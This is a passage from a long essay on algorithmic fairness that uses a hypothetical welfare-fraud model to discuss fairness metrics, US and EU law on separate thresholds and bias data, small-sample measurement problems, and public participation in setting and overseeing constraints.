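| 33% | 67 of 667 | 10% | 5 points |
| 20% (same as group b) | 40 of 800 | 5% | None |

This improvement leaves no one in group b worse off, and the office misses fewer errors because there are fewer to find. Equal error rates and predictive parity then both hold.

As a structural response, the office could phone flagged applicants before opening an investigation and keep paying them in the meantime. The false positive rates would still be 20% and 5%, so the constraints would conflict as much as before, but an honest applicant flagged by mistake would get a phone call instead of losing two months' income. "Escaping" the impossibility therefore accurately describes the translated form, while the phone call only makes the conflict less harmful.

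Green's main example is the decision to jail defendants before trial. Green argues that a reformer should first ask whether differences in risk reflect a social hierarchy and whether detention makes that hierarchy worse, then look for reforms, and only then consider whether an algorithm could help. One possible reform is better access to education, welfare and housing, which can reduce crime. Another is to stop seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. Several US jurisdictions have done this and saw no increase in reoffending. Algorithms could help clear old criminal records. If the answer to both initial questions is no, Green accepts the usual fairness metrics as an appropriate tool.

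Green also argues that perfect prediction would not make detention just. A flawless tool would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity, but a court using it would still jail a larger share of Black defendants, whose higher average risk Green attributes to past and present discrimination. This disparity would violate demographic parity, but the court could satisfy that constraint by jailing more white defendants, which would do nothing about the discrimination.

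These reforms are slower and more contested than changing a threshold. Green accepts that opponents will resist them and that people who share the goal will disagree about what equality requires. But Green points out that each reform can help without the others. Green considers Wong's proposal for choosing fairness metrics democratically too narrow, because the public should also decide how to reform the policy and whether to use an algorithm at all.

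### A question about the wrong thing

A category error is a mistake about what kind of thing something is, such as asking what a number weighs. In an essay on fairness as a category error, published in a 2026 collection, Narayanan distinguishes two ways of asking whether an algorithm is fair. The first concerns the model's statistical properties, which reveal little about harm or justice. The second concerns the whole system that makes the decision, including the institution, its staff and the people it judges, and can't be answered by studying the model alone.

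Kentucky's use of risk scores in bail decisions illustrates the difference. The scores benefited white defendants more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient, while judges in more mixed urban areas changed less. Within a single county, releases rose about equally for both groups. The gap did not arise because the tool was more biased than judges had been, so an auditor who tested only the model would have missed the cause.

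Institutions also matter because a tool can pass a bias test and still be worthless or demeaning. Vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent test of whether its product predicts job performance. One video interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when journalists added a bookshelf to the background. Employers mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs, so poorer people bear most of the indignity. A metric that compares applicants within one system cannot measure this. Narayanan suspects the software distracts from hiring processes that never worked well, in which case a fairness fix would leave those processes broken.

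Narayanan finds few cases in which treating the problem as discrimination led to an adequate remedy, and gives three reasons. Some disparities are symptoms of a failing institution. Some of the worst harms come from a lack of explanations and appeals, which organisations resist providing because doing so requires staff. Other disputes are political, such as the one over Amazon's free same-day delivery. Amazon chose neighbourhoods based on cost, and the share of Black residents who could get the service was less than half the share of white residents. There is a fairness definition to match almost any view of how much of that gap Amazon should close, so Narayanan wants public debate to settle the question.

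Narayanan also doubts that people can state their values before they see the options. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials discover how they weigh goals such as speed and accuracy only by choosing between particular policies. If Lindblom was right, the best ways to learn what people value show them consequences, as the surveys about court transport and food benefits did, and asking them for an acceptable gap in the abstract is among the worst.

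Narayanan sees a fairness metric as at best a diagnostic, a sign that something in the wider system may be discriminatory, and never as a constraint to satisfy. He is more cautious about whether fairness fixes do harm. Many scholars believe that small improvements delay deeper reform, but he notes that this is hard to test.

### While the system is running

A defender of constraints could accept most of this and still point out that the welfare office has to decide whom to investigate tomorrow, while translating the form may take a year. Until then, the model's threshold wrongly flags 20% of honest applicants in group a and 5% in group b, and if the office sets no cap on that gap, it accepts whatever gap the training produced.

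Narayanan's own analysis supports this reply. An algorithm needs explicit goals, and if officials do not supply them, developers may choose whatever is technically convenient. Green describes a related defence, that writing down a trade-off forces people to judge something that would otherwise stay hidden. Green objects that the exercise makes the trade-off look like the only thing to decide. That is a good reason to discuss other reforms as well, but it does not justify leaving the threshold unexamined.

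In 2014, for example, San Francisco's school district considered giving local children priority over those from underserved areas. Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student, presented simulations showing that this would hinder fair access to education, which influenced the district's decision to reject the proposal. The decision did not improve the schools, but it avoided making access to them worse.

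The difference between a diagnostic and a constraint also narrows in practice, because an office that monitors the gap has to set a limit on how large it can grow before someone acts. But a training program that must meet a cap may do so by flagging additional honest people in group b, whereas an official who sees a warning can ask whether the form, the data or the investigators caused the gap. An office could use both, capping the gap in the current model and investigating its cause.

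### When the alternative is not to use it

This reply depends on the system already running, so it cannot justify running it. A defender might add that any office that checks some applications and not others has a threshold, even if it exists only in the caseworkers' heads. Amsterdam's experience lends this some support, since the city dropped its model and went back to caseworkers whom it had found biased in its own test. Green rejects the choice between a flawed algorithm and the status quo, but applicants cannot benefit from a third option until someone funds and organises it.

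Random checks are one such option. The office's original model flags 700 of the 2,000 applicants in groups a and b:

| | Model | 700 random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 560 | 245 |
| Honest people investigated | 140 | 455 |
| False positive rate, group a | 20% | 35% |
| False positive rate, group b | 5% | 35% |

Random checks would, on average, satisfy equalized odds and demographic parity. But the office would investigate more than three times as many honest people as it does with the model, and find fewer than half as many errors. If only wrongful investigations matter, abandoning the model would be a mistake unless the office also did far fewer checks. With 215 random checks, it would investigate about 140 honest people, as it does with the model, but find only about 75 errors.

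But some people object to more than wrongful investigations. A resident who thinks the city should not search personal data for signs of dishonesty might prefer random checks, even at a higher risk to herself. Lowering the false positive rate would not address her objection, which is to how the office selects people. Narayanan raises a similar objection to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit. Some philosophers think this fails to respect defendants as responsible agents. That objection would apply even if COMPAS had treated every group alike.

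Asking where to set the threshold for detention can sometimes lead to the same result as rejecting the model. A court that accepted Stevenson and Mayson's estimate of the harm of detention would detain nobody on the basis of a score. People can choose that outcome only if "nobody" is a permitted answer, so an office that consults them about a constraint should first ask whether it should use the model at all.

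### Several indicators instead of one metric

People who run a system may want to discuss these wider concerns without giving up measurement. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) tried this with Kiva, a US nonprofit whose website lets people make small loans to borrowers around the world. Kiva's recommender system influences which borrowers a lender sees, and therefore who gets funded.

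Nine employees from five departments took part in three online workshops between December 2024 and June 2025, each made up of two one-hour sessions. Participants designed search results for a new lender and a personalised email for an existing one. They listed everything that affected fairness, picked the three most important factors and discussed what prioritising each would do to borrowers, lenders and the local organisations that arrange the loans. The researchers sorted the results using a theory of justice in the workplace:

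| Kind of justice | What it concerns | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional | Whether the site treats and portrays people with respect | Borrowers' age and gender, the emotion a photo conveys, the depth and quality of information |
| Procedural | Whether the way Kiva selects loans is open and consistent | Time left to fund a loan, the share of users who search instead of relying on recommendations, their views of the algorithm |
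| Distributive | Who benefits and who bears the risk | Risk to the lender against benefit to the borrower, feedback on perceived fairness |

Several of these comments could not be expressed as a limit on the gap between groups. One employee worried that a large, clear picture of a smiling face would attract lenders for reasons unrelated to the loan. Another asked how far Kiva should "play God" by deciding which loans deserve attention. A third suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets do with their stalls.

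The indicators are meant to start conversations between departments that see different sides of the same problem, and the researchers do not expect complete agreement. Employees easily named three indicators in each workshop, but nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. One participant proposed weighting each factor and experimenting. Kiva may be unable to avoid weighting, because a recommender has to put one loan above another, and the order reflects some set of weights even if nobody chose them. The planned dashboard has not been built, so there is no evidence on whether the indicators would change any decision.

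Kiva employees spoke for the borrowers, lenders and local partners they worked closely with, none of whom took part. The researchers could not access lenders' details for privacy reasons, and involving borrowers in dozens of countries raised practical, linguistic and ethical difficulties. Relying on employees may have affected the results. One of the two most popular indicators was lender conversion, which measures how many lenders come back to lend again. Employees reasoned that more lending helps borrowers, which is plausible, but Kiva also needs it to keep operating. A borrower might instead have asked whether she could get a loan without showing strangers her photograph.

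## What do law, data and institutions allow?

Suppose a representative group of residents decides that the welfare office may keep its model under two constraints. The false positive rates of groups a and b may differ by at most five percentage points, and neither rate may rise. The model now wrongly flags 20% of honest applicants in group a and 5% in group b, so the office must cut group a's rate to 10% or less. The easiest way is to raise the threshold for group a alone. Whether that is legal depends on the country and on what distinguishes the two groups.

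### Separate thresholds in the United States

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means disproportionately harming one group through a rule that applies to everyone. If a and b are racial groups, a shared threshold may have a disparate impact on group a. A higher threshold for group a reduces that impact but is also disparate treatment, since two applicants with the same score would get different decisions because of their race.

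In 1991, Congress prohibited employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A public welfare office must respect the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Courts let a government classify people by race only if the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test that the Department of Justice (2025), quoting the Supreme Court, calls "daunting". They are less strict about sex and much less strict about most other distinctions, so the office could probably defend separate thresholds if group a consisted of first-time applicants and group b of returning ones.

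The office could also train a new model under the constraint and apply one threshold to all its scores. Race would then influence the design of the model, but two applicants with the same score would get the same decision. The closest precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose such a lawsuit. But the majority accepted that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to people of all races. Setting a constraint before training resembles designing an exam, whereas changing the model after seeing whom it flags is closer to discarding the results.

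The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) is more restrictive. The Justice Department's legal advisers wrote this opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law. They argue that even a race-neutral measure is intentional discrimination if it is meant to alter the racial balance. The welfare office could answer that it wants equal error rates, not equal shares of each race, but it would still have chosen the model for its effect on racial groups. The opinion concerns employers and does not bind the courts, though its constitutional argument would apply at least as strongly to a public body.

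The residents' agreement would not change this. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, an employer that bases decisions on the racial preferences of customers or coworkers is discriminating. A city that relied on a vote would probably be discriminating too.

### Federal policy since 2025

Disparate-impact law gave American organisations a reason to measure gaps between groups and look for ways to reduce them. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". In December, the Department of Justice removed this liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Transportation followed, as did the education department (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026) and the health department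 (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has also stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

The Department of Justice similarly argues that an organisation can only find out whether it risks liability by examining outcomes by race, and that the surest way to remove the risk is to balance those outcomes. Organisations do have that incentive, but an office that stops examining outcomes by race will also miss gaps caused by bad data or a confusing form, which it could fix without favouring anybody.

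The repeals matter a great deal to people who deal with federally funded programmes. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under the Title VI disparate-impact regulations, so only the agencies could enforce them. Where an agency has repealed its regulations, an applicant who can show that the model wrongly flagged people of her race four times as often must still prove that the office intended this, or find a state law that helps her.

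Job applicants are in a stronger position, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the part of the Act on employment, and no agency can repeal a statute. The Office of Legal Counsel has instead proposed a reading that would make each step of a claim harder to win:

| Step in a claim | What the statute requires | The Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The worker challenges a practice | It causes a disparate impact | The worker must show that this practice, and not some outside factor, caused the gap |
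| The employer defends it | It is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Tests and background checks are presumed job-related, and a rational business purpose is enough |
| The worker proposes an alternative | The employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact | The alternative must work equally well, taking cost into account |

The last row would defeat many arguments for a fairness constraint, because a constraint often reduces accuracy. A worker would have to find a model that narrowed the gap, predicted just as well and cost no more. Such a model may exist if the employer never looked for one, but the worker would need access to the employer's data to prove it.

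The opinion leaves Title VII, private lawsuits and state law in place, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. An employer that stopped checking its algorithm could therefore still lose in court. Former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), and the law firm DLA Piper advises employers to keep monitoring for adverse impact.

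Correcting a gap has become riskier for employers too. The EEOC has withdrawn its 1979 guidelines on when employers could voluntarily take race or sex into account, for example after their own analysis had revealed a potential adverse impact. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defense. The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines on hiring tests, the source of the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reports a projected effective date of January 2027, though the EEOC had not yet issued a final rule.

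### The European Union's rules

In the EU, the office must first check whether it may use the data it needs to measure a gap. Privacy law generally prohibits organisations from processing especially sensitive data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex, age or nationality. The AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning those who develop them or market them under their own name. These providers may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep them from third parties and delete them after correcting the bias.

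The European Commission proposed extending this exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, as part of the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026. A model that screens benefit applications would probably count as high-risk under the original Act. Giving each ethnic group its own threshold to correct a bias could itself be direct discrimination under EU equality law, and the exception does not settle whether the office may do so.

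Public bodies and some companies will also have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The Act encourages participation by affected groups only "where appropriate" (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026, *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*), and even that phrase comes from its explanatory preamble.

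A welfare office could therefore complete the assessment without speaking to any applicants. If it did consult them, the Act would not oblige it to adopt the constraint they chose. US discrimination law does not require consulting applicants about a metric either. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for systems such as welfare models until December 2027. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest using the delay to make participation mandatory for public systems with serious consequences.

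### A published number with no limit

New York City requires more measurement of bias than most governments do. Since 2023, employers there may use certain automated tools for hiring and promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary that includes each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 20% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.5.

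The employer has to disclose its impact ratio, but the audit law sets no minimum. An employer with a very low ratio may still be violating other laws. Applicants have no say in which number the auditor calculates. Like demographic parity, the impact ratio ignores qualifications.

An audit that begins after an organisation has decided what to predict can miss a problem with that choice. Ragnedda and Ruiu give the example of an algorithm that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted future costs, and an auditor who checked only whether those predictions were accurate would have approved it. But hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7%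 to 46.5%.

### Unknown and estimated groups

Even where the law allows an office to measure gaps between groups, the office has to know who belongs to which group, and many organisations never ask people for this information. An office still needs it when the model leaves the attribute out. Amsterdam excluded gender and nationality from Smart Check, but could test it for bias only because the city had both on record.

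In the United States, official sources of such data are disappearing. Federal contractors had until 21 September 2026 to stop using a standard form on which workers could disclose a disability, according to DLA Piper. In December the EEOC voted 2–1 to end a 1966 requirement that large companies report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The law firm Seyfarth calls these reports the federal government's most comprehensive source of demographic information on the workforce. Companies can still test their own algorithms without the reports, which never contained error rates, but outsiders lose one way to identify companies that deserve closer scrutiny.

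An office without records can estimate a person's group, for instance from surname and neighbourhood. Suppose the welfare office guesses correctly for 80% of the honest applicants in each group, and its mistakes have nothing to do with who gets flagged:

| | Labelled a | Labelled b |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants who belong to a | 400 | 100 |
| Honest applicants who belong to b | 160 | 640 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 + 8 = 88 | 20 + 32 = 52 |
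| Apparent false positive rate | 88/560 = 15.7% | 52/740 = 7.0% |

The true gap is 15 percentage points, but the office would measure fewer than nine and believe that it was complying with a cap of ten. The office could instead overestimate the gap if the accuracy of the guesses were related to flagging. This would happen if it recognised members of group a mostly when they lived in segregated neighbourhoods, and the model flagged people there especially often.

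Asking people directly is more accurate, but applicants who fear an investigation have reason not to answer. An independent body could hold the answers and give the office only totals. Amsterdam did something similar when it ran the journalists' tests without showing them individual records.

### Forty honest applicants

Perfect records would still leave the problem of small numbers. Suppose the office makes random checks and finds 40 people in one group who filled in the form correctly, four of whom the model had flagged. The observed false positive rate is 10%. Its standard error, which measures how much the rate would typically vary between samples of this size, is

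√(0.10 × 0.90 / 40) = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points

A range of about two standard errors in each direction runs from 1% to 19%. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, runs from 4% to 23%. So the office can't tell from these 40 people whether the group's true rate is closer to group b's 5% or group a's 20%. Estimating a rate of 10% to within two percentage points would take about 860 honest people, and group b contains only 800.

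Dividing applicants by several characteristics at once quickly leaves few in each group. Two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups produce 60 combinations, so the office would need 2,400 honest applicants to find 40 in each, even if spread evenly. If the office calculated a 95% interval for every combination, about three of the 60 intervals would miss the true rate by chance. The office could combine several years of data, but the model or the applicants may have changed over that time. It could also use a statistical model that estimates each group's rate partly from similar groups' data, but this assumes that similar groups face similar errors, which is part of what the office wants to find out.

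New York's rules let auditors leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Among 2,000 applicants, they could leave out any category with fewer than 40 people. Leaving these categories out avoids publishing unreliable ratios, but it also means the smallest groups have no ratio.

The residents' cap of five points therefore needs a second rule for uncertain evidence. If the office acts only when it is confident that a gap exceeds five points, it will rarely protect small groups. If it acts whenever the measured gap exceeds five points, it will often respond to differences caused by chance. With 40 honest people in each of two groups and a true rate of 10% in both, the measured gap would exceed five points about a third of the time. Deciding which mistake is worse is a judgment about fairness, so the residents should make it as well as choosing the cap.

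### Who takes part, and on what terms

The example has so far assumed a representative group of residents, but somebody has to choose and invite them. An evening meeting at city hall will attract people with free time and good childcare. Applicants who fear an investigation may not want to explain their finances to the office that could start one. Payment and an independent host would help with both problems, but they cost money, and the host usually still depends on the office for funding.

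Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. They note that people already contribute to machine learning without recognition, for example by labelling images to prove to a website that they are human. They want designers to treat participation as work, with consent and compensation, and to build relationships that last beyond one project. Paying residents for an afternoon would make the welfare office's consultation less exploitative, but the objection would still apply if the office quoted their support in a press release and left the threshold unchanged.

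A more demanding approach, radical participatory design, makes community members permanent members of the design team. The Federation of American Scientists says they lead the process, outnumber the professionals, own the results and receive equitable pay because they do the same work. Token consultation would be much harder because the team could not meet without them. Each participant would also have to do far more than vote on one cap, and few people on benefits could join if the pay reduced their benefits.

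### Ordinary people as auditors

People can also help by checking a system that others designed. In *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 110 online participants played the role of community auditors for descriptions of government systems, such as one that allocates public housing. They first watched a video about bias in AI and saw how a fictional social worker would audit a hiring tool. Each person then assessed up to three of the 13 descriptions, rating the risk of a mistake and saying which groups it might harm.

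Participants' ratings differed sensibly between systems, averaging 4.33 out of 5 for immigration fraud detection and 3.20 for a system that optimises renewable energy. But they followed the researchers' own severity ratings only loosely, rising by 0.14 points for each extra point of severity on a five-point scale.

In 81.5% of responses, the participant named at least one of the groups the researchers considered at risk, and on average participants named about 52% of those groups. They were good at noticing race and national origin, but identified age in only 43% of the relevant cases and parental status in 29%. Amsterdam's analysts also overlooked applicants with children. A panel could do better than an individual. If ten auditors answered independently and each had a 29% chance of naming parents, at least one of them would do so 97% of the time.

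These percentages measure agreement with the researchers, who decided which groups belonged on the list. People may also have leaned towards disadvantaged groups because of Eric's interest in housing and employment, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. They report that participants sometimes recognised a group as vulnerable without giving it priority in the design, but the individual differences they list are small enough to be due to chance. No participant audited a live system or had a personal stake in one. The study therefore supports asking ordinary people which groups to test, but it provides little evidence about whether they would detect a bias in real data or whether an agency would act on what they found.

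About 79% of participants also agreed that AI systems should take people's backgrounds into account to address past inequalities. This could conflict with US law if "background" includes race, because a public body that followed their advice would have to pass the "daunting" strict scrutiny test.

### Representatives of the people affected

Organisers who consult new people each time have to explain the metrics from the beginning. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) proposes training a standing group of people who are subject to decisions made with AI systems. It is modelled on the Patient Representative Program at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which recruits and trains patients and involves them in overseeing the pharmaceutical industry. The patients advise on the design of clinical trials, the balance of risks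 and benefits, and the outcomes used to evaluate a drug. The FDA began to recognise the value of patients' knowledge during the AIDS epidemic, when patients demanded to be heard.

Under the proposal, the agency that manages much of federal purchasing would involve representatives when it buys AI systems for consequential decisions, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would involve them in writing standards. Congress could add a similar programme to future AI laws.

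The comparison with drugs is useful because choosing a fairness metric, like choosing the outcome of a trial, determines what counts as success before anyone sees the results. But patients and drug companies often share an interest in a treatment that works, whereas a benefit applicant and an investigator may want different things from a system that flags applicants. Trained representatives may also come to think like the officials they meet every month. The Federation of American Scientists recognises the danger of participation-washing and notes that the FDA programme has struggled with access and exploitation. The proposal is for a pilot, so there is no evidence yet on whether representatives would change purchasing decisions or the choice of metric.

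### Control after launch

Purchasing is a good stage to involve residents, because a public body has the most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. Suppose the welfare office buys its model from a company that retrains it every three months. The model could meet the residents' cap in January and exceed it in April without anyone in the city having decided on a change. If the company treats the model as a trade secret, the office may not know that it changed.

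Ragnedda and Ruiu want public contracts to guarantee access to documentation, records of changes, incident reports and independent testing. A contract should also specify whether the office can switch suppliers or shut the system down without losing essential data. Otherwise, residents could decide to abandon the model and discover that the city could no longer process benefits without it.

The office also needs a way to learn of problems between tests, since Amsterdam's model passed its tests and then showed new biases on real applicants. Appeals can help. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* that the ability to challenge a decision is critical to fairness and can reveal systemic errors. If twenty applicants successfully contest flags caused by the same confusing question, the office has a reason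 to change the question. But appeals are a biased sample, because people with time and confidence appeal more often, and people whose faulty applications the model missed have no reason to appeal.

Finally, someone needs the authority to change the constraint, or the office would be stuck with a cap based on old data. But residents have little security if officials can change the cap alone, as lung patients found when a board changed the allocation weights over its own committee's opposition. The office could let officials tighten the cap on their own, provided that neither group's false positive rate rose, but require the residents' agreement to loosen it. In an emergency, officials could suspend the cap for three months, after which it would return unless the residents or the city council had approved a new one.
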